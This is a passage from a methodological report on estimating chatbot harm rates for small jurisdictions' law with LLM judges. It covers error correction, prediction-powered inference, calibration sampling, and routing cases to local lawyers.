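Accuracy was 47 to 60 points lower on Saudi law than on EU law. Changing the language changed accuracy by 5 to 11 points, and GPT-OSS did better in Arabic. Because of usage limits on the free services, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses, 55 of them from Gemini, but the gap between Saudi and EU law is too large for the incomplete data to explain.

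The models' mistakes about Saudi law were also hard to spot. In 15 responses about rights that exist only in the GDPR, no model gave the GDPR's article number. Wrong citations usually pointed to a real article of the Saudi law, often close to the correct one. A judge that only looked for signs of foreign law would miss these mistakes.

Nobody seems to have made both comparisons for judge models. An evaluator could start with 100 tenancy questions on which German and Austrian law give different answers, and have a lawyer from each country confirm the rule. Each question would have two candidate answers, one correct in Germany and the other in Austria. The judge would grade both answers for both countries, in German and in English. Every answer would then be right in one country and wrong in the other, so differences in style or length could not explain the results. Here are invented rates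 of false passes:

| Wrong answers accepted | In German | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Germany | 5% | 8% |
| Question about Austria | 40% | 42% |

With these results, a judge that reads German better would hardly help, so the evaluator should give the judge the Austrian rule. If the rates were instead 5% in German and 40% in English for both countries, the evaluator should have the judge grade in German.

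*CrossLex* (2026) has some of the material for such a test. It poses the same legal problems under Chinese, Californian and German law, and some of its wrong options apply another jurisdiction's rule. But all three jurisdictions are large, so a version for small ones would need new questions.

The software needs testing in both languages too. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models on professional codes of ethics, moved from Russian codes to English-language codes from other jurisdictions. It does not compare the two sets of results, because tests built from the codes of different legal systems don't share a scale. The move also exposed twelve software faults. In one, a program checked English text against a list of banned Russian words and passed the text because it found none.

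## Estimating harm rates from a few expert grades and many model grades

An evaluator who knows how often a judge model errs can correct the harm rate calculated from its grades, even without knowing which grades are wrong. To measure how often the model errs, a local expert grades a calibration sample, a small set of answers that the model has also graded.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about a small state's tenancy law, and 30% of its answers are harmful. The judge model marks 40% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones as harmful. The measured harm rate is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155, or 15.5%, about half the true rate.

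Having the judge grade more answers doesn't fix this. With 2,000 grades, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 17%, so the estimate looks precise but is far from 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. This judge's two kinds of error cancel out when about 7.7% of answers are harmful. It underestimates harm above that rate and overestimates it below. If only 2% of answers were harmful, the judge's estimate would be 5.7%.

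### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Lee and colleagues recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for imperfect tests, such as those used in medical screening. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful answers it rejects (0.40 here), and its specificity, which is the share of harmless answers it accepts (0.95):

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

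In the example, this gives (0.155 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.105 / 0.35 = 0.30, the correct rate. The numerator is the harm rate the judge reported (15.5%) minus the 5% it would report if every answer were harmless. The denominator is the 40% it would report if every answer were harmful minus the same 5%.

The correction works only with error rates that apply to the small state. Suppose the evaluator has no local expert and borrows the rates from a well-known jurisdiction, where the same judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. The formula then gives 0.105 / 0.85, or about 12%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 15.5%. The uncorrected rate is already too low because the judge misses most harmful answers in the small state, and correcting it with the borrowed rates lowers it further.

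Borrowed rates can also reverse a comparison between jurisdictions. If 20% of the chatbot's answers are harmful in the well-known jurisdiction, the judge grades 22% as harmful and the formula correctly gives 20%. The evaluator would conclude that the chatbot is safer in the small state, where the estimate is 12%, although the true rate there is 30%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this when two models shared one set of error rates. The study used questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and measured each judge by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was similar for the two models' mathematics answers (0.64 and 0.67) but very different for their biology answers (0.18 and 0.53). In one comparison, the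 shared correction ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, before trusting a shared correction. The same check would make sense for each jurisdiction, but it requires expert grades from each one, so borrowing error rates saves less work than it seems to.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A calibration sample gives only estimates of the error rates. Suppose the expert grades 100 randomly chosen answers, and the judge grades those and another 2,000. On average, the 100 will include 30 harmful answers and 70 harmless ones. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which in terms of harm is

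[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*₀] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

where *p* is the reported rate, *θ* the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. *N* is the number of answers that only the judge graded (2,000), and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers in the calibration sample.

In the example, the three terms in the square brackets are about 0.00007, 0.00072 and 0.00033. Dividing their sum by 0.35² gives 0.0091, and the standard error is the square root of this, about 9.6 percentage points. The expert grades alone would have a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 points, so with this judge the evaluator would get a better estimate by ignoring the 2,000 model grades.

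Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate is more precise than expert grades alone. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers, it must be right at least 85% of the time on each when about half the answers are harmful, and more often otherwise. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbots' responses. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which is easier to grade.

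### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same grades but avoids dividing by a small number. It counts a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0, takes the judge's average grade over the 2,000 answers, and adds the average of the expert's grade minus the judge's on the calibration sample. In the example, the expert marks on average 30% of the calibration sample as harmful and the judge marks 15.5%, a difference of 14.5 points. Adding this to the judge's 15.5% on the 2,000 other answers gives 30%.

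The uncertainty has two parts:

- The judge's average over 2,000 answers has a variance of 0.155 × 0.845 / 2,000, or about 0.00007.
- The difference between the expert and the judge is 1 for a false pass (18% of answers), −1 for a false alarm (3.5%) and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.18 + 0.035 − 0.145², or about 0.194. Averaged over 100 answers, this becomes 0.00194.

The total is about 0.0020, so the standard error is 4.5 points. The expert grades alone give 4.6 points, so adding the judge's 2,000 grades barely reduces the error.

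A judge that caught 90% of the harmful answers would be much more useful. False passes would fall to 3% of answers, the variance of the difference to 0.065, and the standard error to about 2.7 points.

A tuned version of the method gives the judge's grades less weight when they are poor predictors of the expert's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for pass-or-fail grades and large samples, using the best weight is equivalent to averaging the expert's harm rates for rejected and accepted answers, weighted by the share of answers in each group. The expert would grade as harmful about 77% of the answers the judge rejected and about 21% of those it accepted. Since the judge rejects 15.5% of all answers, the harm rate is 0.155 × 0.77 + 0.845 × 0.21, or about 30%.

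The table compares the methods by standard error and effective sample size. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, defines effective sample size as the number of expert grades that would give the same precision without a judge model.

| Method, with 100 expert grades | Judge catches 40%: standard error | Effective sample size | Judge catches 90%: standard error | Effective sample size |
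|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 4.6 points | 100 | 4.6 points | 100 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 9.6 points | 23 | 3.1 points | 214 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.5 points | 105 | 2.7 points | 278 |
| Tuned version | 4.1 points | 123 | 2.6 points | 314 |

A judge model therefore saves the least expert work where it is least reliable on local law, and those places tend to have the fewest experts. Giving the model the local rule may reduce the number of expert grades needed more than any choice of estimation formula.

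Chen and colleagues tested these methods on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of people's votes (41 to 49 votes) as the calibration sample and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In three of six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, confidence intervals based on the judge alone never contained the true win rate. The corrected 90% intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned prediction-powered inference. But by the standard formula, those 41 to 49 votes alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges seem to have saved no human work. Their J values were only 0.14 to 0.46.

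One advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that it can stay accurate when the harm rate changes. Suppose a new version of the chatbot gives harmful answers 15% of the time and the judge's error rates stay the same, so the judge reports 10.25%. Rogan-Gladen with the old calibration sample correctly gives 15%, but adding the old difference of 14.5 points gives almost 25%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. However, the error rates may not stay the same, since Fiedler's biology results show that one judge can have very different error rates for two models. An evaluator who reuses an old sample should therefore have the expert grade at least some answers from the new version.

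### A limit on how much expert work a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no better than the model it grades can at most halve the number of expert grades needed, however many answers the judge grades. Their result covers pass-or-fail grades, random sampling, and methods that are right on average. They first showed that no such method can be more precise than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. That version multiplies the effective sample size by at most 1 / (1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's grades and the expert's.

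They then assume that the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time and makes at least as many grading errors as the evaluated model gives harmful answers. Under these assumptions, *ρ*² can't exceed one half, so the multiplier can't exceed two.

The judge in the example doesn't meet the assumption, because it agrees with the expert on 78.5% of answers, which is higher than the 70% of answers that are harmless. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out saving more than half the expert grades. But the judge's *ρ*² is 0.196, so the multiplier is at most 1.24. The better judge agrees with the expert on 93.5% of answers, and its multiplier can reach 3.5.

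The saving also shrinks as the chatbot improves. If only 5% of answers were harmful, the better judge would still catch 90% of them and wrongly reject 5% of the harmless ones. It would agree with the expert on 94.75% of answers, slightly less than the 95% that were harmless, so the theorem would apply. The multiplier would be at most 1.7, because about half of the judge's rejections would be false alarms.

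High agreement with the expert does not guarantee that the evaluator will need fewer expert grades. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful and a program marks 5% of answers as harmful at random. It agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and reports the correct harm rate, but its grades are useless for estimating that rate. The evaluator would need as many expert grades to find out that the reported rate was correct as to estimate the rate without the program.

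Dorner and colleagues also checked the limit on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the multiplier stayed below two except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two for every model GPT-4 judged on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot responses. The models tested are old, but the theorem applies equally to new ones.

Calling such a judge "no better" than the chatbot makes sense only if grading an answer is about as hard as writing one. A judge with an official answer in its prompt has a much easier task than the chatbot. The multiplier could reach about 2.3, based on the error rates in the South Korean fire-safety study, where GPT-4o had the agency's replies.

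### Drawing the calibration sample

The formulas assume that the calibration sample is a random sample of the answers being evaluated. If the evaluator instead selects answers that users complained about, or that the expert finds interesting, the correction will be wrong.

Each jurisdiction also needs its own random sample of expert grades. If 100 expert grades cover ten small jurisdictions, the correction may be right for their average and wrong for each one. With ten grades for a place where 30% of answers are harmful, an estimate from the expert grades alone has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points. The same problem arises within a jurisdiction, since a judge model that grades answers about Australia's federal employment law accurately may be less accurate on the tenancy law of New South Wales. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator with a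 version for judges whose accuracy varies between groups of answers. Chen and colleagues list applying these corrections in new geographic contexts as a problem that still needs work.

In the example, a margin of plus or minus five points at 95% confidence requires about 320 expert grades without a judge. The tuned method needs about 270 with the weak judge and just over 100 with the better one.

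These numbers assume that the answers are independent. If the sample contains five answers about each of 20 rules, and the judge lacks knowledge of one rule, it may make the same mistake five times. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same rule, the 100 answers carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how many answers about medical images a hospital could accept without review while keeping the error rate below 20%. Each question had answers from five models. Treating these answers as independent seemed to justify accepting 26.9% of them, but the error rate then exceeded 20%. The valid figure was 6.0%. An evaluator of legal answers should therefore sample many different rules instead of many answers about a few.

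Estimating rare harms requires larger samples. If 2% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain two harmful answers on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Two harmful answers are far too few to measure the judge's sensitivity, and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable with so few cases.

One solution is to add harmful answers from earlier tests in the same jurisdiction. This works with Rogan-Gladen because it uses separate error rates for harmful and harmless answers. Lee and colleagues suggest grading about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect. But the added answers must be as hard for the judge to grade as the new ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the judge's sensitivity look too high.

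The expert can also be wrong. Suppose the expert in the example misses 20% of the harmful answers and wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. The corrected rate will tend towards 25.4% instead of 30%, and a larger sample will only make the wrong number more precise. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts have already settled their disagreements, but these can be large in law. In the German grading experiment that Nagl and colleagues cite, only 42% of the grades were within one point of the exam's average on an 18-point scale. Yes-or-no questions about deadlines should produce less disagreement. Even so, it would be sensible to have two experts grade part of the sample separately, without seeing the judge's grades, and then look up the rule wherever they disagree.

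Evaluators who publish a corrected harm rate should give readers enough detail to check the correction. For each jurisdiction, they should report the judge model's uncorrected harm rate, the model's sensitivity and specificity, the number of harmful and harmless answers in the calibration sample, and how they chose those answers. The confidence interval should cover the uncertainty in both the expert's and the model's grades.

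### Testing whether a judge can replace a grader

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a judge model can be used in place of a human grader. The test needs at least three human graders and usually 50 to 100 items. In the German exam study, two of the six judge models passed it on human-written solutions.

Suppose three local lawyers and a judge model grade the same 100 answers. The evaluator sets one lawyer aside and checks, for each answer, whether that lawyer or the model agrees more closely with the other two lawyers. If the lawyer does better on 15 answers, the model on five, and they tie on 80, the lawyer is ahead by ten percentage points.

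The test allows the judge to do somewhat worse than the lawyer because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 20 points when the comparison is with experts, 15 with trained non-experts and 10 with crowd workers. A t-test then checks whether the lawyer's lead is reliably smaller than the margin, which it is here (*p* = 0.012). The evaluator repeats this for the other two lawyers and adjusts for having run three tests. The judge passes if the lead is reliably smaller than the margin for at least half of the lawyers.

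Passing the test justifies using the judge instead of recruiting another grader of the same kind for the same task. It doesn't show that the judge's harm rate is correct or that it catches most harmful answers. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately, so a judge that passes on Greek law would need a new test for Cypriot law. They acknowledge this may be impractical for hundreds of domains.

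The basic test is also too easy when harm is rare. Suppose three lawyers always agree and mark five of 100 answers as harmful. A judge that accepts every answer is only five points behind each lawyer, so it passes. The weak judge in the main example would fail when 30% of answers are harmful, because it misgrades 21.5% of all answers. At a harm rate of 10%, it would misgrade only 10.5% and would probably pass, while still missing 60% of the harmful answers.

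Calderon and colleagues found something similar when they tested judges on the factual consistency of news summaries. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only judge to pass was a small Mistral model that also gave it very often. Across all the qualities graded in that dataset, the model's scores correlated at just 0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest giving rare labels more weight, which an evaluator of legal harm should nearly always do.

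The human graders must also be good, because a judge model can match weak graders more easily. When there is only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing the judge model with non-experts to see which agrees better with the expert. But in a small jurisdiction, a judge model that doesn't know the local law could pass by doing better than non-experts who don't know it either.

The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which may be too much work for a few busy lawyers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each answer still needs at least three human grades, but they can come from different people. The test repeatedly draws three human grades per answer, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the rise in disagreement is reliably below 10%. The usual agreement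 score corrects for chance, so a judge that accepts everything would lower the score noticeably and should fail.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each case. About 100 items were often enough for the test, but at three expert grades per item, that means 300 expert grades for one jurisdiction. If the experts instead graded 300 different answers, each graded once, their grades alone would give the harm rate in the main example with a standard error of 2.6 points. This is as precise as combining 100 expert grades with the better judge's grades.

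## Choosing which cases go to a local expert

A corrected harm rate describes a chatbot's answers as a whole, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong. This matters when someone will act on individual grades, for example by publishing the accepted answers on a help page. An evaluator can then let the judge model grade most answers and send the rest to a person qualified in local law.

Suppose a judge model has graded 2,000 answers about tenancy in a small state, and a local lawyer has ten hours to check its grades. At three and a half minutes per answer, the lawyer can check about 170. The evaluator needs a signal that identifies the answers the model is most likely to have graded wrongly.

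### The judge's confidence

The simplest signal is the judge's stated confidence. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this with GPT-5.6 on 500 weighted three-sided dice. For each die, the model predicted the results of 100 rolls from a description that was detailed, vague or missing. Its stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged 91 with no information and 15 with almost complete information. Checking the least confident predictions worked no better than checking random ones.

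With no description, the model gave all three sides equal probability. A judge model with no information about a state's tenancy law might likewise default to the most common rule, 30 days, and report high confidence.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found a similar weakness when judge models chose the better of two chatbot answers. When one correct and one incorrect GPT-4 verdict were picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability that GPT-4 assigned to its verdict was higher for the correct one 64% of the time, but many commercial models don't provide this probability.

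Using confidence to choose cases also saves less work when the judge is weak. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a cheap model judged first and passed its least confident cases to Claude Opus. On one benchmark, a strong first model reached 90.7% accuracy by passing on only 10% of cases, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone. A weaker first model had to pass on 80% to come within a point of Opus. A judge that knows little local law is probably more like the weaker model. For the two smaller of the three models in *Chinese Decision* (2026), accepting only confident decisions worked least well in law.

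### Repeating the question

An evaluator can instead have the judge grade each answer several times and send the lawyer the answers that get differing grades. In the three-city study, answers that models repeated more often were less likely to contain hallucinations.

Jung and colleagues also varied the prompt. They showed the judge five examples of one person's past choices, asked for a verdict, and repeated this with examples from four other people. Averaging the five results raised the 64% figure for GPT-4 to 72%. When the choices in the examples were random, the figure still reached 71%, so most of the gain on that dataset came from varying the prompt. This is convenient for a small jurisdiction, which may have no past expert grades to use as examples.

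The gain from routing may be modest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured how much routing cases to a perfect grader improved the choice between several responses. Selecting cases by the gap between the judge's scores captured 5% of the possible improvement. Selecting them by the judge's own margin of error captured 26%, and repeated sampling did about as well. None of these signals helps if the judge has firmly learned the wrong legal deadline, because it will give the same wrong grade every time.

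### Setting the threshold

*Trust or Escalate* also shows how to decide how confident a judge must be before an evaluator accepts its grade. The evaluator chooses a level of agreement with people, such as 90%, and collects a calibration sample, for which Jung and colleagues usually used 500 cases.

A program starts with a very high threshold, so that the judge grades only the cases it is surest about, and counts how often it disagrees with people. If the judge grades *n* cases and disagrees on *k*, the program calculates the largest true disagreement rate *R* for which

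P(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ *δ*,

where *δ* is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, here 10%. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before *R* exceeds the allowed 10% disagreement.

Suppose the judge grades 200 of the 500 cases at a threshold of 0.9 and disagrees with the lawyer on 12. The observed rate is 6% and *R* is 8.8%, so this threshold is acceptable. At the next threshold, 0.8, the judge grades 300 cases and disagrees on 27. The observed rate is only 9%, but *R* is 11.5%, so the program stops at 0.9.

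The method can also use a series of judges. A cheap model grades the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger model with its own threshold. People grade the cases that the last model isn't confident about. With a target of 85% agreement on chatbot conversations, this system graded 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4 graded every case, it agreed with people 78% of the time. But a system that leaves 37% of cases ungraded would send our lawyer 740 answers, more than four times as many as the lawyer can grade in ten hours.

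When harm is rare, a judge can meet a guarantee of agreement by accepting every answer, so the evaluator should instead limit the share of harmful answers among those the judge accepts. To show with 90% confidence that this share is at most 2%, the lawyer would have to check at least 114 randomly chosen accepted answers and find none harmful.

### Why the guarantee lapses in a new jurisdiction

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are random draws from the same population. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold on Californian tenancy answers, where the judge's confident grades are right 94% of the time. In the small state, the judge may apply the rules it learned from larger places with the same confidence but be right only 60% of the time, and the program would keep accepting its grades.

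Jung and colleagues tested only a mild change, using answers from chatbots that were not in the calibration sample. The system still met its target in more than 90% of trials. A new jurisdiction is a bigger change because, unlike a new chatbot, it changes which answers are correct.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, proved that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee accurate confidence scores in a new domain using only ungraded cases from that domain, because two domains can look identical and still differ in which answers are correct. Their experiments covered 13 judges and eight kinds of English-language task. Adjusting the scores with 16 graded cases from the new domain had a "harm rate" (apparently the share of adjustments that made the scores worse) of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for an adjustment carried over from another domain. Even a few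 local grades are therefore useful, although 16 are too few for a strict guarantee.

A threshold may still work in a new jurisdiction even if its guarantee no longer holds. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a change of language voids its method's guarantee, but the method's confidence scores remained more accurate than the models' raw probabilities. Transfer between legal systems can be uneven. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), training a grading model mainly on criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria improved its accuracy by 16.2 percentage points on American housing statutes but only 4.3 on American bar exam questions. An evaluator can find out whether a threshold works in a new jurisdiction only by getting some local grades.

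### Disagreement between judges

Another option is to have several judge models grade each answer and send the lawyer the answers they disagree on. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority choice of 100 people as the correct answer.

The judges disagreed on 681 questions, and their majority vote was wrong on about 251 of these. They were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on 29. Sending every disputed case to a person would have caught 90% of the errors, but people would have had to check two thirds of the cases. These questions were often ambiguous even for people, so judges might agree more often on something more clear-cut, such as a deadline.

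The 29 unanimous errors are more worrying. The judges were wrong on 9.1% of unanimous questions, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using only the best model from each company did not make the panel more independent, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In the Colombian law test, models that missed a multiple-choice question usually picked the same wrong option. Judges that have all learned the larger country's 30-day rule will agree with one another, so the lawyer will never see the answer.

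### Citations that a program can't find

A program can check the official text for every provision that the candidate or the judge cites, and send the case to the lawyer if one is missing. This check doesn't rely on any model's knowledge of the law, but it catches few errors. In the Colombian test, only about one in 30 wrong citations pointed to a provision that didn't exist.

The check would catch more errors if the judge had to quote the words that set the deadline. A program could then search for the quotation in the cited section. If the section sets a 14-day deadline, a judge that applies a 30-day deadline can't produce a matching quotation to support it. The judge could still quote a real sentence that doesn't apply to this tenant, or one from an outdated copy of the statute.

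No experiment described here tests that exact check. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested a related design on general-knowledge questions. A judge model first graded from memory. If it was unsure, it searched the web and graded again, and if it was still unsure, it left the case for a person. When up to 20% of accepted grades were allowed to be wrong, search raised the share of cases that one small judge could grade from 7% to 82% on one set of questions. When the limit was 5%, none of the four judges could grade more than 21% of the cases in any set, and several could grade almost none.

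Badshah and colleagues found that searching made the judge model less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. In law, this might happen when the local text contradicts a rule the model remembers from elsewhere, so these cases deserve a lawyer's attention. However, the study did not include human review, and its judges were small models with at most 14 billion parameters.

### Severe harms

The signals described so far are meant to predict whether a grade is wrong. An evaluator can also send the lawyer every answer where a mistake would be severe, however confident the judge model is. These might include answers about eviction, deportation, criminal charges, and any deadline after which a person loses a right.

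This rule can catch an error that all the judges share, but only if the evaluator recognises the case as severe. The judge shouldn't decide severity, because that can depend on local law it has no information about. In the deposit example, the chatbot's 30 days looks like a minor delay to anyone unaware that the tenant's right to sue ends on day 28. It is safer to have a lawyer list the dangerous subjects in advance and let a program match questions to the list.

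This rule can select more answers than the lawyer has time to check. If 20% of the 2,000 tenancy questions involve a deadline that can end a right if missed, the lawyer has to check 400 answers. The evaluator then has to find more lawyer time, rank the severe cases, or have the lawyer write down each deadline once and use that record to check all the related answers.

### Checking the answers the judge accepts

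When all the judges confidently make the same error, signals based on confidence or disagreement may all fail to flag it. If the question isn't on the severe list, the lawyer will see the answer only if the evaluator also sends a random share of the accepted answers.

Suppose the judge accepts 1,600 of the 2,000 answers and the lawyer checks 80 of them at random. If none of the 80 is harmful, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 4% of the accepted answers are harmful. But if 1% of the accepted answers contain the same mistake about one rule, there is a 45% chance that the sample includes none of those answers.

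Grouping the answers by legal rule helps because a judge model that has learned a rule wrongly will tend to repeat the mistake. If the 1,600 answers concern 60 rules, checking one answer per rule would expose most such mistakes. The evaluator still needs the random sample to estimate how often accepted answers are harmful, because checking one answer per rule gives rare questions too much weight.

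### LeMAJ: grading each legal point

The most detailed figures on saving lawyers' time come from work on contracts. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by Robin AI, a legal technology company, and Amazon Web Services. Four lawyers interviewed for the paper said that they review an answer by checking its separate assertions. To imitate this, a judge model reads the contract, the question and the candidate answer, and splits the answer into "legal data points", each containing one piece of information.

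The judge labels each point correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that is missing. The correctness score is the number of correct points divided by the total number of correct and incorrect points. The relevance score falls when the answer contains irrelevant points or leaves out important ones.

The researchers compared LeMAJ's scores with lawyers' scores on 870 answers about the company's own contracts and 170 about contracts in LegalBench, a public benchmark. The table shows the correlations and the best result from the other automatic methods they tried.

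| | Company's contracts | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: LeMAJ | 0.259 | 0.700 |
| Correctness: best other method | 0.164 | 0.203 |
| Relevance: LeMAJ | 0.370 | 0.354 |
| Relevance: best other method | 0.174 | 0.248 |

LeMAJ did better than the alternatives, but only its 0.700 correlation on LegalBench is high. The chatbot had made so few mistakes on LegalBench that the researchers added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers of their own. This may have raised the correlation a lot, because planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. The correlation was much lower on the company's contracts, where the researchers added no errors.

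Rare errors also make a cheaper judge look better than it is. On one set of answers, lawyers marked 24 of 2,144 points as incorrect. The researchers trained a small model, Claude Haiku, to label the points, and one version reached 82% accuracy without marking any as incorrect.

Splitting answers into points also helped lawyers agree on correctness. Two lawyers gave the same correctness score to 77% of the 150 original LegalBench answers when they graded whole answers on a five-point scale, and to 88% when they labelled separate points. Part of the increase may come from the change of scale, since any two lawyers who find no incorrect points give the same perfect score. Agreement on relevance hardly changed (53% and 54%).

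For triage, Enguehard and colleagues cleared an answer without review if it had a perfect correctness score and a relevance score of at least 0.80, or 0.85 on LegalBench. They report time savings of up to 50% on the company's contracts and 30% on LegalBench. The 50% figure is for non-disclosure agreements, and across all nine types of contract the estimated review time fell 31%, from 107 hours to about 74. The researchers timed lawyers grading answers by hand and with LeMAJ's interface, but they estimated the review time after triage from the share of answers that LeMAJ cleared.

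On LegalBench, LeMAJ cleared 51 of the 150 answers, and the lawyers rated those 51 at 0.96 for correctness on average. Two of them could have been completely wrong, or more could have been partly wrong. More than 90% of the 150 answers were fully correct, so a random third would also have scored well.

All of this material is in English, and the judge had the contract in its prompt, so the results provide little evidence about a judge that has to recall a small state's tenancy act. The same method might work well on the deposit answer if the prompt contained the act instead of the contract. The judge would mark "30 days" as incorrect, mark the advice about photographs as correct, and add the missing deadline for suing. The correctness score would be 0.5, but five more pieces of harmless advice would raise it to 0.86. An evaluator should therefore copy LeMAJ's triage rule, which sends an answer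 to a lawyer if even one point is incorrect, instead of setting a pass mark for the correctness score.

### Hours, costs and the division of labour

A lawyer needed three to four minutes per LegalBench question, but averaged more than seven for the company's contracts. At the slower pace, our lawyer could grade only about 80 answers in their ten hours. The American lawyers in *JudgmentBench* cost about $200 an hour, so a calibration sample of 500 local answers would cost about $5,800 at three and a half minutes each. Jung and colleagues paid $15 an hour to the 21 people who graded chatbot conversations for one of their analyses. Methods that look cheap in such studies may be too expensive when every grader has to be a lawyer.

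One way to use less of the experts' time is to have them write reference answers and rubrics once and let the judge apply them to many answers. Whether this saves time depends on how long the material takes to write. Experts needed three hours per item for *PLawBench*, while the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* needed 4.7 minutes to grade an answer with a rubric. At those speeds, an item saves time only if the judge uses it on more than 38 answers. A sentence that states the deadline and cites the section might take ten minutes to write and save time by the third answer. Elaborate rubrics, such as those with marked passages, make more sense for questions that an evaluator will put to every new chatbot.

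The experts also have to revise the material when the law changes, starting with the reference answers that a program has flagged for citing an amended provision.

In a place with a dozen tenancy lawyers, the lawyer who writes the reference answers may also be the one who checks the judge model's grades. That lawyer would probably miss a mistake in their own reference answers. If the budget covers only a few hours of a second lawyer's time, those hours are better used to check the reference answers than to grade more chatbot answers, because one wrong reference answer can make hundreds of grades wrong.

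### When experts disagree

Some cases remain uncertain even after a lawyer has graded them, because another lawyer would grade them differently. Signals based on confidence tend to pick out these cases. In *Trust or Escalate*, an average of 82% of people agreed with the majority verdict on cases the judge models declined to grade, compared with 90% on cases they graded.

Lail tried to separate a judge model's ignorance from real disagreement between people, using 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Sending people the 10% of cases with the highest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when cases were ranked by total uncertainty, which includes disagreement between people. But choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so an evaluator may not need the statistical model. For law, a reasonable equivalent is to start with rules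 on which no expert has yet graded an answer.

Two lawyers who disagree about a deadline can look it up, but if they disagree about whether a dismissal was reasonable, a third opinion may not settle it. The evaluator should record this second kind of disagreement instead of counting it as the judge model's error.

### Hiding the judge's grade

A lawyer who is shown the judge's grade and asked to correct it may be more likely to agree with it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this kind of help with 410 online workers, who labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations. Without help, the workers' majority choices included 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels. When other workers saw the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this.

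GPT-4's suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but they made them more confident. They also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who saw its suggestions.

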